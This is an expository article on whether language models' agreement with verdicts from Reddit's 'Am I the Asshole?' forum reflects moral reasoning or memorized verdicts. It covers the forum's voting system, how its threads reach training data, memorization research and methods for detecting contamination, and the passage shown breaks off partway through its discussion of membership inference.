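# Memorized crowd verdicts as a confound in evaluations of model values

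## How online crowd verdicts became a test of model values

Many people ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for advice on quarrels with their families, partners and colleagues. To learn what moral standards that advice follows, researchers often give a model real disputes that people have already judged and count how often it reaches the same verdict. The disputes come most often from "Am I the Asshole?" (AITA), a forum on the discussion site Reddit where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Researchers often take high agreement with the forum's verdicts as a sign that the model has learned something like ordinary moral sense.

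The threads and their verdicts are public, and language models learn from public text. A model that agrees with the crowd may have worked from the facts of the case, or it may be repeating a verdict it memorized along with the case, which is called verdict recall. Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data, makes verdict recall possible.

### From a post to a verdict

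A thread begins with a post whose title starts with "AITA" or, for something the poster has not done yet, "WIBTA" ("would I be the asshole"). The story follows. The 7,500 posts that Botzer, Gu and Weninger (2021) collected in *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* average 381 words.

Readers reply with a label and their reasons. YTA ("you're the asshole") means the poster is at fault. NTA ("not the asshole") means the other party is at fault and the poster is not. ESH ("everyone sucks here") means everyone is at fault, and NAH ("no assholes here") means no one is. Readers use a fifth label, INFO, to request more information without giving a verdict. Researchers often group the four verdicts into two classes, "at fault" (YTA and ESH) and "not at fault" (NTA and NAH).

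Other readers then vote on the replies. The forum's guidelines ask them to upvote comments whose label they think is correct and to downvote only spam, harassment and off-topic comments, according to Goglia, Vega and Gandelli (2025) in *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations*. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) explains that only labels in top-level comments, which reply directly to the post, count towards the result. About half of the 6.4 million comments that Goglia and colleagues gathered have no label.

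A bot closes the vote and attaches the verdict to the post as a visible tag. Nothing users write afterwards changes the verdict. The Ringer (2020) reported that the moderators had introduced the bot about a year earlier and that it labelled each post 24 hours after publication, though later accounts give 18 hours.

Published accounts disagree on what the bot counts. Goglia and colleagues write that it adds up the upvotes of all comments carrying each label, and Diggit Magazine's *r/AmItheAsshole* also describes a search through all the comments for the most popular judgment. Botzer and colleagues instead treat the highest-rated comment as the community's judgment, as does WHYY's *What's fueling the rise of AITA*, which quotes the forum's founder. *‘Am I the Bad One’?* (Alhassan, Zhang and Schlegel, 2022) gives both versions.

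The two rules can produce opposite verdicts. Suppose one YTA comment has 900 upvotes and three NTA comments have 400 each. The top-comment rule gives YTA, while adding up the votes gives NTA by 1,200 to 900. The top-comment rule has better support because it fits the forum's ranking system, in which the author of the most-voted judgment earns a point towards a public title. The web page *amitheasshole flairs* describes this system, though it also refers loosely to a bot that "tallies the comments". The choice of rule probably makes no difference on most threads, because votes pile up heavily on one side, but it matters on divided threads, where the official verdict may be the opinion of whoever wrote the top comment.

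NTA is by far the most common outcome. Of the 1.26 million labelled comments in Botzer and colleagues' collection, which covers 2017 to August 2019, 57% gave NTA, 30% YTA, 7% NAH and 6% ESH. The bot's records for November 2022 to early April 2023 show an NTA verdict on 72% of posts and YTA on 16%. The first figures count comments and the second count verdicts on whole posts, so the higher NTA share does not necessarily mean the forum grew kinder. Each post gets only the winning verdict, which exaggerates any majority among its comments.

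### Who votes, and how independently

The best description of the crowd comes from an August 2019 survey, which a journalist ran with the moderators' help for VICE's *On Reddit’s ‘Am I the Asshole?’ This Is Who Decides*. More than 15,000 people answered, about 1.5% of the forum's users at the time. About 77% were between 18 and 34, and only 3.4% were 45 or over. More than 68% lived in North America and 22% in Europe, and over 80% were white. Three quarters placed themselves somewhere on the left, and 83% called themselves at least slightly liberal on social issues. On a standard questionnaire about moral concerns, they gave the most weight to harm and fairness and the least to purity. Women made up 63% of respondents, but that figure may be too high, since women tend to answer surveys more often than men and one moderator suspected that the forum's angrier young men had skipped this one.

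Just over half of the respondents had never posted or commented, and only 3.6% commented frequently. Lurkers can still vote, but they choose among verdicts that a much smaller group has written. According to the bot's records, only 1,494 users had written the winning comment on at least thirty threads.

The voters also don't judge independently of one another. Readers who open a thread see the leading comments first, with their labels, and then vote. *amitheasshole flairs* reports that the eventual top comment appears an average of 14.5 minutes after the post, although the contest for top comment stays open for 18 hours. Early comments may win because quick regulars are good at guessing the forum's mood, or because early votes attract more votes. The average alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but an experiment on a different site supports the second. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral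 and Sean Taylor reported in *Science* in 2013 that a single random upvote, given to a comment when it was posted on a social news site, raised its final score by 25% on average.

Chen and colleagues distrusted AITA's vote totals for this reason and counted labelled comments instead. Their experiment found that seeing how the forum had split, without any arguments, can change people's moral judgments. They built a dataset called MORALMOMENTS from 135 of the forum's dilemmas and 54,827 verdicts in the comments, and recruited 2,159 adults through the survey platform Prolific to judge two dilemmas each. Participants gave a verdict, saw some information and then judged again. Among those who saw only the split, 8.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 3.2% in a control group that instead labelled each dilemma with a topic and learned nothing about other people's verdicts.

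Goglia and colleagues found what looks like the opposite of herding. Once the official verdict appears on a thread, later commenters give fewer labels and move away from the winning one, though they mostly keep to its favourable or unfavourable side. But these commenters are newcomers who chose to join a settled argument (only 1% of users come back to give a new verdict), and the study measured what people write rather than how they vote. The findings are therefore weak evidence about herding during the hours that decide the outcome.

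MORALMOMENTS also provides data on whether people outside the forum judge its posts the way the forum does, which matters for any claim about "human" moral judgment. Participants gave their first verdicts before they saw anything about the crowd. In the group that would later see the forum's split, 633 of 1,072 first verdicts (59%) matched the majority of the forum's comments. In the group that would see both the split and how certain the commenters were, 608 of 1,084 (56%) did. Random guessing between the two possible answers would match the majority about 50% of the time.

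Those percentages are low partly because Chen and colleagues picked divisive posts. Of the 135 posts, 105 had a minority of at least 30%, and outsiders would surely agree with the forum more on ordinary threads. Still, the average minority share was 34%, so a labelled comment drawn at random from one of these threads would side with its majority about 66% of the time. The outsiders' agreement was seven to ten points lower. They were also older than the forum's users (38.7 on average) and more geographically spread, with nearly a quarter living in South Africa. On hard cases, then, the crowd verdict reflects a particular community and its habits, and a model that matches the verdict closely is agreeing with that community.

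### From threads to datasets to tests

AITA attracted researchers because volunteers had already labelled its posts for free. Training a program to recognise moral judgments normally requires writing scenarios and paying people to rate them. On AITA, hundreds of thousands of people had written up their own conflicts, and volunteers had attached one of four labels to each. Researchers could easily download the material in bulk from Pushshift, an outside archive of Reddit.

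Elle O'Brien published an early collection in 2020, with reusable code and a simple statistical classifier that tried to predict the verdict from the text. Scruples, which Nicholas Lourie, Ronan Le Bras and Yejin Choi released soon afterwards, paired 32,000 anecdotes from the forum with 625,000 individual judgments, so users could see how divided the crowd had been as well as which side won. Scruples supplied part of the training data for Delphi, a 2021 system that answered ethical questions in free text, gave yes-or-no judgments and compared pairs of actions. Delphi was trained on 1.7 million labelled examples from several sources.

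Alhassan and colleagues also used O'Brien's code. They collected about 175,000 posts from 2020 and 2021 and trained several language models of the time to predict the verdict, which they reduced to two classes. The best model reached 87% accuracy. They cautioned against drawing conclusions about the moral capabilities of such models, since the task was to predict what one forum would say.

RoBERTa, one of the two best models, could not have recalled the posts from its original training, because Facebook released it in 2019, before any of them existed. Unless the researchers' own training set contained near-copies of the test posts, the model must have learned the forum's general standards from thousands of other threads and applied them to new cases. Such norm learning can evidently take a model a long way towards matching the crowd's verdicts without any stored answers.

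As general-purpose chat models improved, researchers stopped training models on AITA and began pasting posts into a prompt and asking for a verdict. They had used agreement with the crowd to measure how well a classifier had learned its task, but now used it to measure the values a model already had. Others used the same threads to test whether models flatter their users. In the older studies, researchers had split the threads into training and test sets themselves, so they knew which cases the model had trained on. With a commercial chat model, only the developer can know this, and often the developer has not checked.

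### How the threads reach a language model

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, a program goes through an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) so that the model better predicts each word from the words before it. Most passages only contribute to the general patterns of language, fact and opinion that the model learns, but it becomes able to reproduce some passages, especially those that occur many times. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on example conversations and ratings of its answers so that it follows instructions, takes a certain tone and declines certain requests. An AITA thread can enter pretraining as ordinary web text, and it can enter post-training if someone uses it as an exercise. The training cut-off is the date after which no text entered the training data.

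Reddit has long been a source of training data for language models, though not always directly. For GPT-2, in 2019, OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, but not the discussions themselves. Dolma, an open training corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, does include Reddit posts and comments, and general web crawls can also pick up forum pages. If a post and its comments stay in one document, the model is trained on the case together with its verdict, but splitting them into separate documents may lose that link.

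Reddit announced licensing agreements with Google in February 2024 and OpenAI in May 2024, giving both companies structured access to its content. It has also filed lawsuits over unlicensed access. The first, in June 2025, alleged that Anthropic had scraped the site to train its models, which Anthropic disputes. In October 2025 Reddit sued the search company Perplexity and three data-scraping firms. The claims in these lawsuits are allegations, but the contracts are good evidence that Reddit text is available to two of the largest developers. They do not establish that a particular thread was used to train a particular model.

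Threads can also reach a training corpus from sources other than Reddit. Research datasets are a particular concern for recall, because a file such as Alhassan and colleagues' stores the verdict in a column beside the text of the post. Inverse's *NTA or YTA?* mentions YouTube channels that read posts aloud, and there has been at least one podcast. News articles repeat the stories too, often with the outcome. VICE, for example, recounts the case of a boss who fired an employee after the employee's parents died, and prints the verdict straight after it. A developer that kept every Reddit page out of its corpus could still collect the best-known cases.

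Exposure is therefore likely to be very uneven, with many copies of a few famous threads and one copy or none of most others. The famous threads may also have atypical verdicts. Botzer and colleagues found that posts in ten other Reddit forums earned higher scores when the top comment judged the poster favourably. If AITA follows the same pattern, the threads that circulate most will lean towards NTA even more than the forum as a whole does.

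### Agreement beyond the base rate

The dominance of NTA creates a problem separate from memorization. In one published test set, the forum's verdict is NTA for 76.4% of posts. A model that answers NTA to everything would agree with the crowd 76.4% of the time without judging any of the posts.

Chance-corrected agreement removes this free credit. The usual measure for two judges is Cohen's kappa:

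$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each judge assigned labels at random while keeping their own label frequencies. For the model that always answers NTA, both are 0.764, so kappa is zero. A second model might also answer NTA on 76.4% of the posts but agree with the crowd on 80% of them. With the other labels merged into one, its expected agreement is 0.764² + 0.236², or about 0.64, and its kappa is (0.80 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64), or roughly 0.45. The two models differ by less than four points in raw agreement, but kappa indicates no discernment in the first and a moderate amount in the second.

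Krippendorff's alpha is similar but can handle more than two judges. Chen and colleagues define it as $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha calculates chance disagreement from the judges' pooled label frequencies, so the model that always outputs NTA scores about −0.13. For comparison, four experts who rated how certain AITA commenters sounded reached an alpha of 0.69.

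Neither measure accounts for recall. A model that relied only on a memorized label for every thread would score a perfect 1 on both.

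## What recall would predict, and what reasoning would predict

A model that recalls the crowd's verdict on a post and one that reaches it by sound judgment will give different answers only when something about the post changes. A useful test therefore starts by predicting how each should respond to that change.

### Routes to the crowd's verdict

A model may have trained on a copy of the thread and recall the verdict when it sees the post again. Recall can't help with posts published after the training cut-off. It should help less with obscure posts, which exist in few copies, and with heavily reworded posts. If a researcher changes only one morally relevant fact, so that the case calls for a different verdict, a model that relies on recall should still give the old one.

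Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, produced this effect with WinoGrande, a test of common sense made up of pairs of nearly identical sentences with opposite answers. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and inserted test questions into the training text, using only one sentence from each pair. They chose the questions at random, along with how often each appeared (up to 256 times). On the other sentence from each pair, the models scored worse than on questions they had not trained on in any form. Recall can therefore push the score on altered cases below that of a model with no memory of the originals.

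Rewording can also prevent recall. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, trained small models on text containing up to 3,162 copies of a set of competition mathematics problems. The models trained on the most copies solved nearly all of the problems in their original wording, but almost none when the problems were reworded. However, a verdict is a single label, much shorter than a worked solution, so a model may need less of the original wording to recall it.

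Recall may instead come from a retelling, such as a news story that summarizes the dispute and reports the outcome. Rewording should reduce this kind of recall less, because the model learned the story in other words. Wei and colleagues tested something similar by training models on paraphrases instead of exact copies. The models could still supply personal details from paraphrased biographies, but after training on paraphrased exam questions, they did no better than random guessing on the originals. A memorable AITA story with a known outcome is probably more like a biography than an exam question, though no one has tested that comparison.

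Norm learning should carry over to new AITA posts, as it apparently did for RoBERTa, but perhaps not to other moral questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Olmo 3 on half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both. On MBPP, a set of programming tasks, training on exact copies raised accuracy by 17 points on the half used in training and by 9 on the other. Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not improve. Wei and colleagues saw little or no improvement on questions left out of the training data, but they inserted only questions with answers. Spiesberger and colleagues trained on worked reasoning. AITA comments usually include reasons, so the Spiesberger result is the closer parallel.

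A model can also score well by guessing NTA ("not the asshole"), or by reacting to style, such as an apologetic tone, without weighing the conduct. These shortcuts work on new posts as long as the forum's habits stay the same, but a model that uses them should give the same verdict even when the facts change. A model that reasons about the case should keep its verdict when only the date or wording changes, and depart from the old verdict only when the facts no longer support it.

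| Route | Post from after the cut-off | Less popular post | Reworded post | Relevant fact changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall from a copy | Agreement falls | Agreement falls | Agreement falls if the wording changes a lot | Old verdict persists |
| Recall from a retelling | Agreement falls | Agreement falls, since few obscure posts get retold | Agreement holds better | Old verdict persists if the story is still recognizable |
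| Norm learning | Agreement holds, unless the forum's standards shift | Agreement holds | Agreement holds | Verdict changes if the forum cares about that fact |
| Common label or style | Agreement holds while the mix of labels and styles does | Agreement depends on that mix | NTA guesses hold, reactions to style may not | Verdict rarely changes |
| Case reasoning | Agreement holds | Agreement holds | Agreement holds | Verdict changes with the facts |

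Norm learning and case reasoning predict almost the same results. They differ mainly where the forum gives unusual weight to some fact, so most tests that rule out recall still leave both possible. The popularity column is the weakest evidence of the four, because popular threads may be more or less divisive than obscure ones, and that alone would change agreement.

### Memorization as a causal effect

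A correct verdict on a thread from the training data does not establish recall, since the model might have reached the same verdict without it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, deal with this by comparing models that trained on a text with models that did not:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}[M(A(S), x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}[M(A(S), x)]$$

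Here $S$ is a random selection of training texts, $A(S)$ is the model trained on it, and $M$ measures how well that model does on the text $x$. The first term averages over selections that include $x$, and the second over those that leave it out. Zhang and colleagues used the share of words the model predicted correctly as $M$. For AITA, $M$ could be 1 when the model gives the crowd verdict and 0 otherwise. If models trained on a thread match its verdict 90% of the time and models trained without it match 75% of the time, the thread's counterfactual memorization is 0.15.

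To estimate these averages, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three datasets, giving each model a random quarter of about two million documents. Among documents with near-copies elsewhere in the data, those with more copies tended to have lower scores (a correlation of −0.39), because a model that misses one copy can still train on the others. For a famous AITA thread, the comparison should therefore leave out every repost, dataset entry and article that gives the verdict away. Otherwise, a widely copied thread could appear barely memorized.

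The same method can measure how much one text helps a model predict another. For two nearly identical news reports, training on the first improved the model's prediction of the second 73% as much as its prediction of the first. The figure was 47% for two accounts of an ice hockey game in slightly different words, and 17% for two reports of a turkey recall that shared less text. These are single examples, and shared wording makes the second text easier to predict. A model could learn how a story ended without being able to predict how a second writer would tell it.

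Only a large developer can train hundreds of commercial-sized models for this comparison. Training even smaller models is expensive enough to force compromises. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) applied the idea to models that predict which of two answers people prefer, but left out each pair of answers only five times, which made the estimates noisy.

*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) offers two methods that need less computation and work on a single model. Both estimate the average effect for a group of texts, so they can't show whether a model memorized a particular text. The difference estimator subtracts performance on texts outside the training data from performance on texts inside it. It gives the right answer if the training texts were chosen at random. The difference-in-differences estimator compares how much performance on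 each group improved during training. It works even if one group is harder than the other, provided both would have improved equally without memorization.

### Repetition, model size and prompt length

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave models the openings of passages from their own training data and counted how often they produced exactly the next 50 tokens (words or pieces of words, about 25 words in total). The share of passages they completed this way rose roughly with the logarithm of the model's size, the prompt's length and the number of times the passage appeared in the training data. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, completed 33% of passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt.

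General skill at prediction explains little of this. A model with 1.3 billion parameters completed 40% of the passages, while a GPT-2 model of similar size, trained on different text, completed about 6%. But the sample was chosen to include many repeated passages, so these percentages are far higher than they would be for ordinary training text.

Later experiments support the effect of size. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) found that the amount a model can memorize grows in proportion to its number of parameters, even when the data contain no patterns to learn. Lesci and colleagues found stronger and longer-lasting memorization in larger models, and none that lasted in the smallest (70 million parameters). In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter model needed fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter one. However, the same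 number of copies had less effect in a training set of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. Commercial developers have increased both model size and training data, so the net effect on a given thread is hard to predict.

A model's recall of a text also depends on when the text appeared in training. Wei and colleagues found that the finished model had forgotten texts inserted only during the first quarter of training, but retained texts inserted only during the last quarter more strongly than texts spread throughout. Developers usually shuffle their data, so a thread's publication date is weak evidence of when it appeared in training.

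How many copies it takes depends on what the model has to produce:

- Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, found no word-for-word recall beyond 50 tokens for book passages with fewer than eight copies. At 128 copies, their 8-billion-parameter model reproduced 248 of 500 passages exactly for 8,000 tokens.
- In the mathematics experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, scores barely moved up to 10 copies and reached their ceiling at around 100.
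- Wei and colleagues detected higher accuracy after a single copy on three tests that required only a short answer or a choice between options.

An AITA verdict is a choice between a few labels, so the last result is the most relevant. But a single copy would probably have less effect on a commercial model, because its training set may be more than a hundred times larger than the one in that experiment.

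An average AITA post is about as long as the longest prompts Carlini and colleagues tried, so pasting in the whole post should favour recall. Xu and colleagues found that the very beginning of the training passage was the strongest cue, and that prompts starting even slightly later triggered much less recall. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) reports the same pattern. A test that drops a post's title and opening lines could therefore miss memorization that the full post would have revealed.

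Popular threads are the most likely to be memorized because they have the most copies. The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that a small proportion of texts on the web are repeated very many times. Fame seems to add little beyond the number of copies. When Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and unpopular books into training data equally often, the smaller model memorized both about equally well, and the larger one memorized the popular books only slightly better.

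A model can also memorize a passage from inexact copies. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) trained a model on ten versions of a 100-token passage, then scored how well its predictions distinguished passages it had trained on from new ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Ten exact copies gave a score of 0.90, and ten versions that differed in four tokens gave 0.87. With about a third of the tokens replaced, the score was 0.68, compared with 0.59 for a single copy. In a later version of the paper, Shilov and de Montjoye describe this memory as "predominantly syntactic rather than semantic", meaning it depends more on shared wording than on shared meaning. Reposts and videos that read an AITA post aloud should therefore reinforce the memory more than a journalist's summary does. Developers' usual filters for duplicate text also tend to miss near-copies.

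Commercial chat models also memorize text. With the right prompts, Stanford researchers extracted large parts of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, as reported in heise online's *Autocomplete*. Few AITA threads can have been copied nearly as often as that book, but a verdict is far easier to memorize than a chapter.

### Estimating the share of recalled verdicts

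Suppose a model agrees with the crowd on 80% of posts from its training data ("seen" posts) and on 72% of posts from after its cut-off ("unseen" posts). A simple formula converts the gap into an estimate of recall. Let $m$ be the share of seen posts that the model answers by correct recall, and assume that it treats the rest like unseen posts:

$$a_{\text{seen}} = m + (1 - m)\,a_{\text{unseen}}, \qquad m = \frac{a_{\text{seen}} - a_{\text{unseen}}}{1 - a_{\text{unseen}}}$$

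With these scores, $m$ is 0.08 / 0.28, or about 0.29. This is much larger than the eight-point gap because the model would have matched the crowd on 72% of the recalled posts anyway. If the two groups are comparable, the gap is the average counterfactual memorization of the seen posts. The scores don't show how the model handles the other 71% of seen posts, and norm learning or a habit of answering NTA could explain many of those answers. The estimate is imprecise in small samples. With 500 posts in each group, a 95% confidence interval for $m$ would run from about 0.11 to 0.43.

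The formula assumes that seen and unseen posts are equally difficult, but newer posts can involve unfamiliar events, divide the crowd more or contain fewer NTA verdicts. An older model that trained on neither group can help correct for this, much as in a difference-in-differences estimate. Suppose the older model agrees with the crowd on 68% of the seen posts and 65% of the unseen posts. The newer model then improves on it by 12 points on the seen posts and 7 on the unseen posts. Without recall, the newer model should have reached about 75% on the seen posts, so $m$ drops to 0.05 / 0.25, or 0.20. This correction fails if the newer model's general improvement helps more with one group than with the other.

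Difficulty can also vary within the seen posts. Models are most likely to recall popular threads, and if those are easy, recall changes few verdicts and raises the score only slightly. An eight-point gap implies that the model recalled 53% of the seen posts (0.08 / 0.15) if it would have matched the crowd on 85% of the recalled posts without recall, but only 16% (0.08 / 0.50) if it would have matched on half of them.

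The formula also assumes that a model always gives the stored verdict when it has one. Post-training may interfere with recall. Schaeffer and colleagues found that further training on similar problems made heavily contaminated models worse at predicting the solutions they had memorized. Sampling the output more randomly also cut these models' scores by up to a factor of 40, but mostly on long solutions, so one-word verdicts should be less vulnerable. A model that had stored 57% of the verdicts but used them only half the time would produce the same 80% and 72% as one that had stored 29% and always used them. The formula therefore measures how much a model recalls under a particular prompt, which can be much less than it has stored.

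Changing the question format can also hide recall. When Wei and colleagues inserted WinoGrande questions in one format and tested them in another, models did worse on them than on unseen questions. Similarly, if a researcher asked for a blame score instead of an AITA label, agreement could be lower on seen posts than on unseen ones, which would make $m$ negative.

A model can also memorize the wrong verdict, since a thread contains dissenting labels as well as the winning one. If one in ten recalled verdicts came from a dissenter, the model would have to recall verdicts for 44% of the seen posts to produce the same gap (0.08 / 0.18).

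## Looking for the threads in the training data

To compare a model's agreement on seen and unseen posts, a researcher has to know which posts the model trained on. Anyone can search the training text of a few open models, but researchers have to infer whether a commercial model trained on a post from the model's behaviour, and most methods for this work poorly on single posts.

No published study appears to have looked up individual AITA posts in an open corpus or tested whether a model recalls the verdicts of particular threads. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) treats recall as a real risk and filters out posts that a model recognizes as AITA material. But *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), which compared chatbot advice with top comments on another Reddit forum, calls exact memorization of specific threads unlikely "given the scale of Reddit". Scale alone is a weak argument because the best-known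 threads exist in many copies.

### Searching an open corpus

The Allen Institute's Dolma corpus is the best place to look. Its Reddit portion contains 80 billion tokens from 378 million posts and comments, written between December 2005 and March 2023. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of how well models predict text from different sources, ranks AITA third among Dolma's forums by number of posts, behind AskReddit and politics. The institute trained its first OLMo models on Dolma, so their training data probably includes many of the older posts that researchers use as test cases.

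A researcher can search the training data for a particular post with infini-gram, a search engine for word sequences of any length, which *Infini-gram* (2024) scaled to a trillion tokens. The program lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there (a "suffix array"). All occurrences of a phrase are therefore adjacent in the list, and the program finds them by repeatedly halving the search range, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens. For an AITA post, the researcher would search for several distinctive passages from different parts of the story and read the documents that contain them. Stock phrases such as "throwaway account because" would match thousands of other posts.

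*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) introduced the institute's tool of the same name, which uses the same kind of index but starts from a model's answer. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the tool splits the answer into tokens and, from the start of each word, finds the longest stretch that also occurs in the training data. It then trims stretches that break off in the middle of a word and discards any that lie inside a longer match. For an answer about the singer Celine Dion, the matches include "Her career took off when she won the 1988".

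OLMoTrace is less useful for verdicts. The label "NTA" and the usual reasons for it appear in a vast number of comments, so a match can't show which thread, if any, the model drew on. The tool also fails when the wording changes slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on programs with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on those longer than 15 it fell 30 to 45 percentage points behind a rival method at ranking the true source first or near the top, because each new name broke the text into short pieces that many documents shared. Changed names and ages in a reposted AITA story would break up the text in the same way.

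A post can appear in Dolma without its verdict. The bot adds the verdict to the thread as a tag, so it isn't in the post's text. The sample records in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) show that Reddit archives store each comment as a separate record with an ID that points to the post, so a developer who wants whole threads has to reassemble them.

Dolma tested three formats on a model with 1.2 billion parameters: every post and comment as a separate document, comments joined into dialogues with posts kept separate, and each thread as a single document. The model scored best with the first format, so Dolma uses it. Dolma also leaves out comments shorter than 500 characters, which removes every one-line verdict. The story is therefore in one document and the longer judgments are in others. A model trained on this data could still connect them, since commenters often repeat the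 facts of the case, but the link is much weaker than in a complete thread.

Other parts of the same corpus may keep a post and its verdict together. A crawled web page can contain the post, the verdict tag and the leading comments. Another possible source is Elle O'Brien's dataset of about 111,000 records, each with a post's title, text, verdict and score, according to her description on the website of DVC, a data-management tool. Dolma's builders found complete copies of several language-model test sets in their corpus, many in the code portion, because people upload datasets to public code repositories. They had already filtered out data-heavy file types such as CSV, so an AITA file would have to have been in another format.

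Later open models have fewer obvious sources of AITA text. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) lists no separate Reddit source in OLMo 2's training data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) also lists none for midtraining, a shorter stage after the main pretraining that uses more carefully selected text. But both stages include web crawls, which may contain Reddit pages. A model trained on fewer AITA posts doesn't necessarily recall fewer verdicts, because it may learn more from one crawled thread that includes the verdict than from several copies of the post alone.

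*Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the institute used GPT-4o mini to rewrite Reddit posts and their comments as multiple-choice questions, which make up 5.9% of the midtraining data. This format is nearly ideal for teaching verdicts because it ties each post to a short answer. But the institute used only "academically-relevant" forums, which probably don't include AITA. The main web data pose a different problem because the institute removed duplicates and then repeated the pages it rated highest up to seven times. A page that appears once in the source collection can therefore appear seven times in training.

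Pythia, a family of open models often used in memorization research, is less suitable for studying AITA. Its training corpus, the Pile, has a Reddit-derived part, but OpenWebText2's *Dataset Replication* explains that this part, like GPT-2's training data, contains the pages users linked to and not their discussions.

### Counting shared word sequences

Developers rarely look for a test item as a whole, because a single typing error would hide it. They usually count how many of its short word sequences also occur in the training data. Shi and colleagues use sequences of 13 tokens (13-grams):

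$$\eta = \frac{\text{number of the text's 13-grams that occur in the corpus}}{\text{number of 13-grams in the text}}$$

They treat a text as unseen if $\eta$ is below 20%. The texts that passed this filter still had an average overlap of 5.31%.

Some overlap is normal because people reuse phrases. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) measured how much documents held back from the Pile's training data overlapped with that data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in held-back Wikipedia articles also occurred in the training data, as did 41.0% of those in medical papers. AITA posts have their own stock phrases, so a researcher would need to measure the typical overlap for unseen AITA posts, using ones written after the corpus closed.

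The method fails when someone rewrites a post even lightly. Counting in words for simplicity, an average AITA post of 381 words contains 369 13-word sequences. If a reposter changes every thirteenth word, 29 words in all, each sequence contains one changed word and $\eta$ falls to zero. The story is still more than 92% identical to the original, and a model could probably learn from it almost as well as from an exact copy, given Shilov and colleagues' findings on near-copies. A journalist's summary might share no long sequence with the post except in quotations.

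*Social Chemistry 101* (2020), a dataset of everyday social situations, contains copies that such a check would miss. It includes 30,000 AITA titles, with "AITA for" removed and the wording changed to the present tense. One entry, "banning my ex from my Spotify account", is too short to contain a 13-gram. The dataset leaves out the forum's verdicts, so a model can train on a case from it without learning the outcome.

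The Allen Institute ran into a related problem when it removed test questions from Olmo 3's midtraining data. Its tool looked for matching word sequences and then checked the surrounding text. An early version mishandled DROP, a test that asks short questions about long passages, so the developers changed the tool to compare passages, questions and answers separately. For multiple-choice tests, they matched the full answers instead of the letters A to D, because a letter alone can't identify a test question. An AITA test has a long passage and a three-letter answer, so a word-matching tool can find the story but can't confirm the answer. The institute searched only for tests in its own evaluation suite.

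Searching by meaning would catch more retellings. A program can convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its content and then look for similar lists. But AITA has many disputes about weddings, in-laws and shared rent, so someone would have to read the results to separate retellings from similar disputes between other people.

### Membership inference

When the training data are secret, researchers can try membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. Most versions use the fact that a model usually predicts text better after training on it. The simplest measures how well the model predicts the whole text. Others adjust for how predictable the text is in general, for example by comparing the result with a second model's or dividing it by the text's size after compression with zlib.

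*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a popular method called Min-K% Prob, which uses only the words that the model finds most surprising. An unseen text probably contains a few words that the model did not expect at all, while training on the text should have made even those less surprising. The score is

$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{x_i \in \text{lowest } k\%} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

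Here $p$ is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the earlier ones, and $E$ is the number of tokens in the lowest $k$ per cent. A score above a chosen threshold counts as "seen". The following probabilities are invented, and each word counts as one token:

| Word | I | banned | my | ex | from | my | Spotify | account | last | night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
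| Without training on the sentence | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| After training on it | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

With $k$ = 20, the score uses the two lowest of the ten probabilities. Without training, these belong to "banned" and "Spotify", and the score is (ln 0.001 + ln 0.01) / 2, or −5.76. After training, it is (ln 0.05 + ln 0.10) / 2, or −2.65. A threshold of −4 would classify both correctly. But an unseen sentence of ordinary words, such as "I asked my wife to come home early last night", could also score −2.65, and the method would wrongly count it as seen. AITA posts mostly describe familiar situations in plain language, so this error could be common.

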